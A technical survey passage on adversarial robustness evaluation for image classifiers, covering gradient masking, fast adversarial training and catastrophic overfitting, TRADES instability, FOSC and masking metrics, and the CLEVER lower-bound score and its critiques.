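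The input is just as vulnerable as before, because the boundary on the right is still at 0.5. But the slope at the input is now $+1$, so FGSM moves left to $-0.6$, where the margin is 0.4, the classification is correct and the loss is low.

The gradient at $t = 0$ is accurate, since the margin does fall to the left. Following it leads to a boundary at $-1$, so a gradient search reports a distance of 1, twice the true distance. Bisection between 0 and $-1$ finds nothing closer. PGD started at the input does no better than FGSM, because each step moves farther left. At any budget between 0.5 and 1, both attacks fail and the input wrongly counts as robust.

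PGD can find the boundary if it starts from a random point. The margin peaks at $t = 1/12$ and falls after that, so a search that starts beyond the peak moves right and reaches the boundary at 0.5. If PGD draws its starting point uniformly between $-0.6$ and 0.6, about 43% of starts are beyond the peak, and ten restarts almost always include at least one of these.

Random starts, like random directions, are much less effective in high dimension. In 3072 dimensions, a uniformly random start typically moves only about 1/96 as far along a given sign pattern as a perturbation that uses the full budget in that direction. The peak in the example is a sixth of the way to the boundary, so a random start would almost never pass it. Random starts can help with real networks if the gradient is misleading only very close to the image, or if slight noise in every pixel is enough to change the gradient.

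### Single-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with single-step examples, and trained an Inception ResNet v2 in the same way. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that moves towards the class the network considers least likely. For the randomised attack, they spent half of the budget on a random change to every pixel and the other half on one gradient step from there. They also transferred 20 attacks from other networks and kept the most successful. The table converts their error rates at a budget of 16/256 into accuracies:

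| Network | No attack | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 78.0% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 80.4% | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 65.5% |

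The second network's accuracy is 73.4% under the single-step attack and 35.2% under the randomised attack, which also computes only one gradient. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 35.2%. The randomised attack was also stronger than the attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than a first step along the network's own gradient.

Two of the five warning signs from the 2018 study therefore appear on this network, but both depend on which attacks are compared. The transferred attack is stronger than the single-step attack but weaker than the two-step attack, so a researcher who used the two-step attack as the white-box test would not see the black-box warning sign. On Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack is also stronger than the randomised attack.

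Single-step training increased Inception v3's average gradient norm from 0.10 to 0.17, so saturation does not explain these results. The gradient's direction became less useful, with the average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations falling from 0.13 to 0.02. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against an undefended Inception v4, where they caused a 31.1% error rate, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to weaken the attack as well as to resist it.

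Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks, whose weights are fixed, so the network being trained cannot influence those examples. Accuracy under the best transferred attack rose to about 66% for Inception v3 and 73% for Inception ResNet v2. Two gradient steps again beat the randomised attack, as expected when gradients are useful. But white-box iterative attacks succeeded about as often as before, so removing some of the masking did not make the networks robust to them.

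### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on the randomised attack does not reliably solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it classified over 90% of that attack's examples correctly but only 18.0% of PGD's. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had more success with a starting point drawn uniformly from the whole budget and a larger gradient step, reaching 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training.

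They also found that FGSM training can fail very suddenly. A network that has become moderately robust drops to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, show how much depends on small details of the training attack:

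| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the image itself, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

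The two collapsed networks have some of the highest accuracies on unperturbed images, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and accuracy under FGSM is actively misleading. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured accuracy under both FGSM and PGD during one training run. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a researcher who tested only with FGSM would have reported that robustness had doubled.

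They traced the change to what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. When the value is 1, the gradient's direction does not change and FGSM finds the best perturbation for a linear loss. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the loss a few 255ths away.

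PGD still works on such a network because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so the collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training perturbations lacked variety. FGSM started from the image itself changes every pixel by exactly the full budget, so the network may learn to resist only such changes. They found, in support, that PGD's perturbations on a collapsed network tend to be smaller than the full budget for many pixels. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD's training examples to change every pixel by the full budget, and the resulting network was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.6% against 50.5%), so variety in the size of the changes is evidently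 not necessary for robustness.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter in $\ell_2$, keeping it where FGSM's linear approximation is better. When they stopped both runs early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A random start also only postpones the collapse. It raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delays the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

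*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that random starts matter because they let the network recover after a collapse. In its experiment, FGSM training without random starts also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. This explanation is compatible with the linear-approximation account, which concerns how a collapse begins.

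Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which shows that it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies slight pixel noise and so switches many of the network's units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks, so they proposed GradAlign, a general penalty on misaligned gradients during training. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation budget they tried, but it made FGSM training about three times slower.

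### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and others proposed in 2019, is a common baseline for new defences. It minimises

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(x+r)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two such vectors differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The training attack usually takes ten steps, which should make it harder to mislead than FGSM.

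Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it can still happen. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. These two runs differ only in their random seed:

| Run | No attack | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
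| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is 4 points more robust than the other under PGD but only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, the only attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Researchers often keep the version of a network that scores highest under PGD during training, and this practice favours masked networks.

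Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten depended heavily on the settings:

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed all ten cases. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at 3 or 6. A published TRADES score therefore needs a check without gradients if the model was trained with a low $\beta$ on many classes, but TRADES scores are not suspect in general.

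The likely cause is the divergence term. The training attack perturbs images to increase the divergence between the probabilities at the original and perturbed images, while the weights are updated to reduce it, and the network can end up fitted to that attack's particular perturbations. When Li and colleagues replaced this attack with PGD on the correct label, the difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack stayed at about 4 points. They don't recommend the change as a solution because accuracy without an attack fell from 53.4% to 50.3%.

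### The First-Order Stationary Condition

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues use the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which they take from a 2019 paper by Yisen Wang and others. It measures whether an attack has finished its work. If $x^k$ is the point that PGD reaches after $k$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x + r - x^k,\; \nabla L(x^k) \big\rangle = \varepsilon \|\nabla L(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\; \nabla L(x^k) \big\rangle.$$

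This is the most that the loss could still rise within the budget if it were linear with the slope at $x^k$. It is zero if the gradient at $x^k$ is zero, or if every pixel with a nonzero slope is already at its limit in the direction that increases the loss. A large value means that PGD stopped at a point where this linear approximation still allows a considerable increase in loss, which is typical of a search on a rugged loss surface.

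In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. The cosine between the gradient signs at different PGD steps changed sharply in the same epoch. Some unstable runs later recovered without intervention, after an unusually large update to the weights. The proposed correction imitates this:

1. Compute FOSC on the validation images after each epoch, along with accuracy under PGD.
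2. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
3. Never select a network whose FOSC is above the threshold, however high its accuracy under PGD.

With the same seeds as the unstable runs, the correction reduced the average difference between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 of regular runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%. The correction therefore seems to have made the networks more robust and the PGD scores more accurate. The user has to set the algorithm's threshold, and because FOSC depends on the scale of the gradients, a value that suits one network may not suit another.

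FOSC doesn't detect masking when the attack converges away from the decision boundary. In the one-dimensional example, with the loss equal to $-g$ and a budget of 0.6, PGD from the input ends at $-0.6$. The slope of the loss there is $-1$, so FOSC is $0.6 \times 1 - (-0.6)(-1) = 0$. This indicates perfect convergence, but the class changes at 0.5, in the other direction. A search that stopped at 0.3, on its way to that boundary, would have a FOSC of 0.78. FOSC is also zero when saturation makes the gradient round to zero. A high value is a reason to distrust PGD, but a low one doesn't show that the attack found the nearest boundary.

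### Measuring masking as a matter of degree

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) looked for a metric of how strongly a network masks its gradients that would not require designing a new attack for each defence. He tested five metrics on 25 CIFAR-10 networks: three undefended, 11 with simple defences and 11 from published papers.

- **Gradient norm** is the average length of the loss gradient.
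- **FGSM–PGD cosine** compares the directions of the two attacks' perturbations.
- **Linearisation error** is the relative error in the predicted class's logit when a linear approximation at the image replaces the network.
- **PGD collinearity** is the average cosine between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps.
- **Robustness information** is the cosine between the margin's gradient at the image and at the boundary point that DeepFool finds.

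Gomes first used attacks to decide which networks had masked gradients. He looked for three of the five warning signs and for a large difference between the results of FGSM and stronger attacks. He judged six networks to be masked. Three had been trained with single-step training, including one with catastrophic overfitting, and a fourth had its weight gradients clipped during training. The other two used published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

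FGSM's perturbations raised the accuracy of one of the single-step networks from 71.0% on unperturbed images to 77.0% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unperturbed images, so the FGSM figures cannot be correct estimates of it. The problem is harder to detect in Adversarial Interpolation, whose accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Comparing only those two attacks would have suggested that the PGD figure was sound, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 39.0%, so the PGD figure was at least 34 points too high.

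These are the ranges of each metric on the test images, at a budget of 8/255 where one applies:

| Metric | Six masked networks | 16 other defended networks | Three undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.09–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
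| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

The first three metrics separate the masked networks from the other defended ones without overlap. Gomes recommends the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity. None of the three separates masked networks from undefended ones, which also have strongly curved loss surfaces, although PGD always finds adversarial examples for the undefended networks. A low cosine therefore suggests masking only in a network that also appears robust.

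Gradient norm fails as a sign of masking because the two published defences have small gradients. The testing package that Talluri (2026) describes in *AUTO-ART* flags masking when the average gradient norm is above 0.1. The package calls this quantity FOSC, although it is not the measure that Li and colleagues use. If the gradients of Gomes's networks are on the same scale, that threshold would miss two of the six masked networks and flag two of the undefended ones.

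Robustness information comes closest to measuring the angle between the gradient and the shortest path to the boundary, which is what matters for estimating distance. Gomes suspects that it failed because it relies on DeepFool. The SuperDeepFool experiments support this explanation, since DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 pointed far from the shortest path.

The clean separation is weaker evidence than it looks. Gomes partly defined masking by the difference between FGSM and stronger attacks, so a metric that compares FGSM with PGD was likely to match that definition. The dividing line between 0.48 and 0.58 also comes from the same 25 networks and has not been tested on others. Gomes warns that the values vary between architectures, so each architecture needs a robust network as a reference. The metrics cannot certify that this reference is free of masking.

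## The CLEVER score: estimating a lower bound from sampled gradients

The metrics that Gomes tested can warn that an attack's distance is unreliable, but they don't supply a better distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which samples gradients around an input and uses their lengths to estimate a lower bound on the minimal distance. CLEVER doesn't search for an adversarial example, so a failed search can't inflate the score. The method remains a standard reference, and a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), presents it as the way to estimate local Lipschitz constants with extreme value theory.

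### From the steepest slope to a lower bound

If the margin is $g(x)$ at the input $x$ and never falls faster than a rate $L$, it cannot reach zero within a distance of $g(x)/L$ from $x$. CLEVER uses the local Lipschitz constant as $L$, which is the steepest rate at which $g$ changes within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$.

To derive the bound, take any perturbation $r$ inside the ball and add up the slopes along the straight line from $x$ to $x + r$:

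$$g(x + r) - g(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla g(x + s r) \cdot r \; ds.$$

By Hölder's inequality, which gave the exact distance in the linear case, the integrand is never larger in absolute value than $\|\nabla g(x + sr)\|_* \|r\|$. If $L$ is the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_*$ in the ball, then

$$g(x + r) \ge g(x) - L\|r\|,$$

and the margin stays positive while $\|r\|$ is below $g(x)/L$. Nothing is known about slopes outside the ball, so the bound cannot exceed $R$:

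$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right).$$

The dual norm appears, as in the linear case, because it measures how much a perturbation of a given size can change the margin. If the margin is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the bound equals the distance. Curvature makes the bound loose, by an amount that depends on $R$. For $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$ at $t = 0$, where the true distance is 1, the steepest slope within $R$ of the input is $1 + 2R$. With $R = 1$ the bound is $2/3$. With $R = 5$ it drops to $2/11 \approx 0.18$, because the ball now includes steep parts of the curve far beyond the boundary. With $R = 0.5$ the bound is capped at $R$, so it is 0.5. The bound is largest at $R \approx 0.78$, where it is also about 0.78.

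Hein and Andriushchenko derived the same bound in 2017, but they could calculate $L$ only for networks with one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues gave a simpler proof and extended it to networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Such a network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but its output stays continuous, so the proof still holds.

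The bound uses only the gradient's length, not its direction, so masking affects it differently from a gradient-based attack. In the one-dimensional example of a network that has learned to mislead FGSM, a gradient search reported a distance of 1 when the boundary was at 0.5. The steepest slope within 0.6 of that input is 6.2 and the margin is 1, so the bound is 0.16, which is loose but correct. The sawtooth example doubled the distance that an attack found. Its gradients are twice as long as those of the underlying linear function, so the same formula would give half the true distance. Gradients that are too short make the bound too large, because $L$ is in the denominator. Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER concerns this case, and CLEVER's developers replied that BPDA solves the problem.

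### Estimating the steepest slope

Backpropagation gives the gradient at any chosen point, but finding its greatest length in a ball with thousands of dimensions is intractable. CLEVER estimates the maximum from random samples:

1. Choose a rival class and form the margin function $g$.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius $R = 5$ and compute $\|\nabla g\|_*$ at each.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
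4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its right end-point as the estimate of $L$.
6. Divide $g(x)$ by this estimate, and report the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

Weng and colleagues used these values throughout. The result is a targeted score for one rival class. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes.

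Each score, for one image and one target, takes 512,000 gradients, computed in 500 batches. On the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so a score takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score.

The fitting step rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution, and shift and rescale it as $n$ grows. If the result settles into a distribution that isn't concentrated at a single point, that distribution belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit:

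$$P(\text{maximum} \le y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

and the probability is 1 from $a$ upwards. The parameter $a$ is the right end-point, $b$ sets the spread and $c$ the shape.

This works well when the samples cover the region. For $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$ with $R = 1$, the true maximum slope is 3, and the largest of 1,024 randomly sampled slopes averages about 2.996. The fitted endpoint should recover most of the missing 0.004.

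Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because a gradient length in the ball cannot exceed $L$. This reasoning has a small gap, since the maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution instead. ReLU networks pose another problem. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gradient length of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, so a large enough batch would almost always contain the highest one, and the batch maxima would have no spread left to fit. A batch of 1,024 is probably nowhere near this limit, because the number of possible values is normally very large. Even so, extreme value theory no longer justifies the fit, and whether the curve suits the data has to be checked empirically.

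Weng and colleagues also compared CLEVER with Wood and Zhang's 1996 estimator, which uses the change in output between pairs of random points instead of gradients. On their CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the older estimator gave an average score of 2.63 for the least likely class, above the average distance of 0.84 at which the Carlini–Wagner attack had found adversarial examples. CLEVER gave 0.16. The older estimator failed for the same reason as random search. The line between two random points is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the margin changes very little along it. For a linear margin in 3072 dimensions, even the steepest of 256,000 random pairs would give only about a twelfth of the true slope. The gradient gives the steepest direction at each point, so CLEVER only has to search for the point where the slope is largest.

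### The published scores

Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores for 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a small network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the latter, one with defensive distillation and the other with bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output. The table lists the average $\ell_2$ score alongside the average distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on every image.

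| Network | Carlini–Wagner distance | CLEVER score | Score as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 74% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 48% |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 56% |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 46% |
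| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 28% |

Every average score is below the attack's average distance, as it should be for a lower bound. Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER agrees well with the robustness that attacks indicate. The agreement is clear between datasets, where both methods give much larger numbers for MNIST, but it is weaker within a dataset. On MNIST, the undefended convolutional network has the second-largest attack distance but the lowest CLEVER score. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network has the largest attack distance, but the network with one hidden layer has the highest CLEVER score by a wide margin.

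Distillation raised the score by 20% on MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, while the attack distances rose by 3% and 46%. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation makes a network more resilient. The saturated softmax that defeated the early attacks did not cause the higher scores, because CLEVER uses the logits. Larger logits would not raise the score either, since multiplying them all by 40 multiplies both $g(x)$ and $L$ by 40. But the attack distance is only an upper bound on the true distance, and its 3% rise on MNIST is little support for a 20% gain in robustness.

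The $\ell_\infty$ scores are much lower relative to the attacks, between about a tenth and a third of the distances found by an iterated version of FGSM. An estimate this far below the attack distance could mean that much closer adversarial examples exist, or that the bound is loose.

*CLEVER*, Zhang's guide to the released code, compares three targets for one ImageNet photograph of a bustard on a ResNet-50. The scores for the second most likely class, a random class and the least likely class are 0.13, 0.61 and 0.64, and the Carlini–Wagner distances are 0.16, 0.82 and 0.85. The score correctly picks out the easiest target here, but it does not on some other networks. For a one-hidden-layer CIFAR-10 network, the scores for the same three kinds of target averaged 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62, although the attack distances rose from 0.26 to 0.67 and 1.12.

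### Scores above an attack's distance

No adversarial example can be closer to an image than a true lower bound. If any attack, even a weak one, finds an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, then the score is not a lower bound for that image.

Weng and colleagues counted such cases for three ImageNet networks, using up to 100 images. The percentages below are the share of images whose $\ell_2$ score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance:

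| Network | Target class | Average score | Average attack distance | Score above attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | least likely | 0.524 | 0.628 | 25% |
| Inception-v3 | random | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| Inception-v3 | second most likely | 0.234 | 0.287 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | least likely | 0.357 | 0.767 | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | second most likely | 0.134 | 0.212 | 1% |
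| MobileNet | least likely | 0.617 | 0.837 | 4% |
| MobileNet | random | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| MobileNet | second most likely | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0% |

They describe CLEVER as accurate for most examples and note that on Inception-v3 the excess was fairly small. But at least 25% of the bounds were wrong, and a better attack could raise that share by finding shorter distances.

The attacks did not refute the remaining 75% of the scores, but this is far from confirming them. Suppose the true distance for an image is 0.1, the score is 0.3 and an attack finds 0.6. The score is below the attack's distance, as a lower bound should be, but it is three times the true distance. A method that gave every image a score of zero would also pass this test, so passing is weak evidence unless the score is also close to the true distance. In $\ell_\infty$, no score exceeded an attack's distance on any of the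 three networks, but the average scores were only 0.001 to 0.003, compared with attack distances of 0.006 or more.

The averages for the smaller networks show more failures. Weng and colleagues used the same images and targets for the score and the attack, so if the average score exceeds the average attack distance, at least one image must have a score above its attack distance. This happened in $\ell_2$ for all three kinds of target on the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, where the average score for the least likely class was 3.31 and the average attack distance was 2.35. It also happened for the second most likely class on both one-hidden-layer networks. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262. The scores also make bounded ReLU look like a better defence than it is. In the untargeted comparison, it raised the MNIST score by 16%, while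 the attack distance fell by 11%.

Weng and colleagues suggest judging an attack by the difference between its distance and the CLEVER score. A large difference may mean that a stronger attack exists, and they take the small differences on ImageNet as evidence that the Carlini–Wagner attack is nearly optimal. That conclusion would follow if the score were a proven lower bound, but it is an estimate that can exceed the true distance, as Goodfellow objected. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats his objection and calls it a soundness problem.

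### Where the samples lie

The volume of a ball of radius $\rho$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $\rho^d$. A point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ therefore lies within $\rho$ of the centre with probability $(\rho/R)^d$. Its median distance from the centre is $2^{-1/d} R$, which is $R/2$ in one dimension and about $0.9998R$ in 3072 dimensions.

With $R = 5$, the typical sample is at distance 4.999, and the closest of 512,000 samples would usually be at about 4.98. The inner ball of radius 4.5 contains less than $10^{-140}$ of the full ball's volume. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at average distances between 0.16 and 0.29, so uniform sampling would measure slopes only at points many times farther from the image than the boundary is. At distance 5, a sample is a copy of the image with random noise of about 9% of the pixel range.

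If the network is steeper near the image than at distance 5, the samples underestimate $L$ and the score is too high. If it is steeper at distance 5, the score is lower than it needs to be. A smaller radius would be more useful. Once an attack has found an adversarial example at distance 0.2, the minimal distance cannot be more than 0.2, so setting $R$ to 0.2 caps the score without ruling out any valid lower bound, and it excludes slopes farther away that are irrelevant to the bound.

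The published experiments may not have sampled this way. In *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, the sampling script released with CLEVER, the $\ell_2$ option generates random perturbations of length about 1 and multiplies each by a random factor between 0 and 3. The resulting lengths are spread evenly from 0 to about 3, and roughly a tenth of the samples are within 0.3 of the image. The script then clips the pixels to their valid range, which shortens some perturbations. This sampling is neither uniform in the ball nor consistent with $R = 5$, but it is a better design for small distances than the paper's. The script includes the second-order method added in August 2018, after the original experiments, so those experiments may have used another rule.

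A radius of 5 would make little sense in $\ell_\infty$ anyway, because pixel values span a range of 1 and about nine in ten values drawn uniformly within 5 of the original would be invalid. The released code measures the gradient's $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms at the same points, derives all three scores from them, and does not cap the scores at $R$. If the original runs used the same sampling rule, the average score of 3.31 for bounded ReLU was larger than the longest perturbation sampled, so even a perfect estimate of $L$ within the sampled region could not have justified it.

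Samples do concentrate near the ball's surface in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of CLEVER, which draws them uniformly from the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes this sampling and keeps the cap on the score, because the estimated Lipschitz constant might not apply to larger perturbations. This package and the original code may therefore give different scores for the same network and image.

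### What a good fit can miss

Weng and colleagues checked the fit of the reverse Weibull distribution with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed maxima depart from the fitted curve. Between 93% and 100% of the fits, depending on the network, norm and target, had a $p$-value above 0.05, so the test did not reject them. They conclude that the curve's end-point is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

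The test was easier to pass than this suggests. In *clever.py*, Weng and Zhang run each fit from seven starting values of the shape parameter and keep the result with the highest $p$-value. Fitting the curve and selecting it on the same 500 maxima both make the $p$-values too high, because the usual calculation assumes a curve chosen before seeing the data. When the best fit has a $p$-value below 0.001, the code uses the largest sampled gradient instead.

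A more serious problem is that the test compares the curve only with the sampled gradients. Suppose the margin depends mainly on the distance $t$ that a perturbation moves along one direction. The margin is $2 - t$ until $t = 1$, then falls nine times as fast and reaches zero at $t \approx 1.11$, which is the true distance. The correct local Lipschitz constant is 9, so the bound is $2/9 \approx 0.22$.

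Random perturbations move very little along any given direction. In 3072 dimensions, the largest $t$ among 512,000 uniform samples from a ball of radius 5 is only about 0.42, or about 0.2 under the released code's rule. Every sampled slope is therefore about 1, and the score is about 2, nearly twice the true distance. If the slope varies slightly with the other coordinates, the maxima will vary too and may fit a reverse Weibull curve perfectly, with an end-point near 1.

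Taking more samples does not help much. Weng and colleagues recommend increasing the number of batches until the score stops changing, but doubling that number here extends how far the samples reach only from 0.42 to 0.44. The score would look stable long before any sample reached the steep region. A simple gradient attack would reveal the error, because the gradient points straight at the boundary throughout and leads to an adversarial example at a distance of about 1.11. Although CLEVER was meant to replace strong attacks, it is therefore most useful when combined with one.

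### The second-order version

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues derive another bound for networks whose margin can be differentiated twice. It uses the slope at the input itself and limits how quickly that slope can change. Let $b$ be the dual norm of the gradient at $x$, and let $a$ be the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball. The margin then satisfies

$$g(x + r) \ge g(x) - b\|r\| - \tfrac{1}{2}a\|r\|^2,$$

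and solving for the point where the right-hand side reaches zero gives

$$\beta_2 = \min\left(\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g(x)}}{a},\; R\right).$$

For $g(t) = 2 - t - t^2$ at $t = 0$, the margin is 2, the slope has size 1, and the second derivative has size 2 everywhere. For any $R$ of at least 1, the bound is $(-1 + \sqrt{9})/2 = 1$, which equals the true distance. The original bound was 0.78 at best and 0.18 for $R = 5$.

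CLEVER again estimates the maximum, $a$, by sampling. At each sampled point it runs power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction of strongest curvature. Stopping early underestimates the curvature and raises the score. The method does not suit ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and so have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. When $a$ is close to zero, the formula becomes the linear estimate $g(x)/b$, which can be above or below the true distance.

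Weng and colleagues tested both versions in $\ell_2$ on a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, using 100 batches of 200 samples:

| Target class | Carlini–Wagner distance | Original score | Second-order score | Images with higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |
| Random | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Second most likely | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |

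The second-order score was higher for most images only when the target was the second most likely class. All the averages are between about 14% and 26% of the attack's distance, so the exact result for the parabola did not hold for a real network. Because both scores are estimates, keeping the larger one makes it more likely that the result exceeds the true distance. This risk would not arise with two proven lower bounds, since the larger would also be a proven lower bound.

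## The staircase counterexample to CLEVER, the reply and later tests

CLEVER can overestimate the minimal distance when its samples miss a steep region, even if every sampled gradient is correct. In a short theoretical note from 2018, which includes no experiments, Goodfellow constructed a worse case, where the gradient is zero at almost every point but the decision boundary is close. CLEVER's developers replied with a modified version of the score, and other researchers later tested the original score on networks not designed to mask gradients.

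### A classifier made of steps

Goodfellow starts from an undefended margin function $g$ that changes steeply around the input and places a staircase function in front of it:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}.$$

The function $h$ rounds each coordinate up to a multiple of $1/c$. With $c = 255$, these multiples match the brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so $h$ leaves stored images unchanged and $f$ classifies them as $g$ does. Any adversarial example for $g$ stored in such a file therefore also fools $f$.

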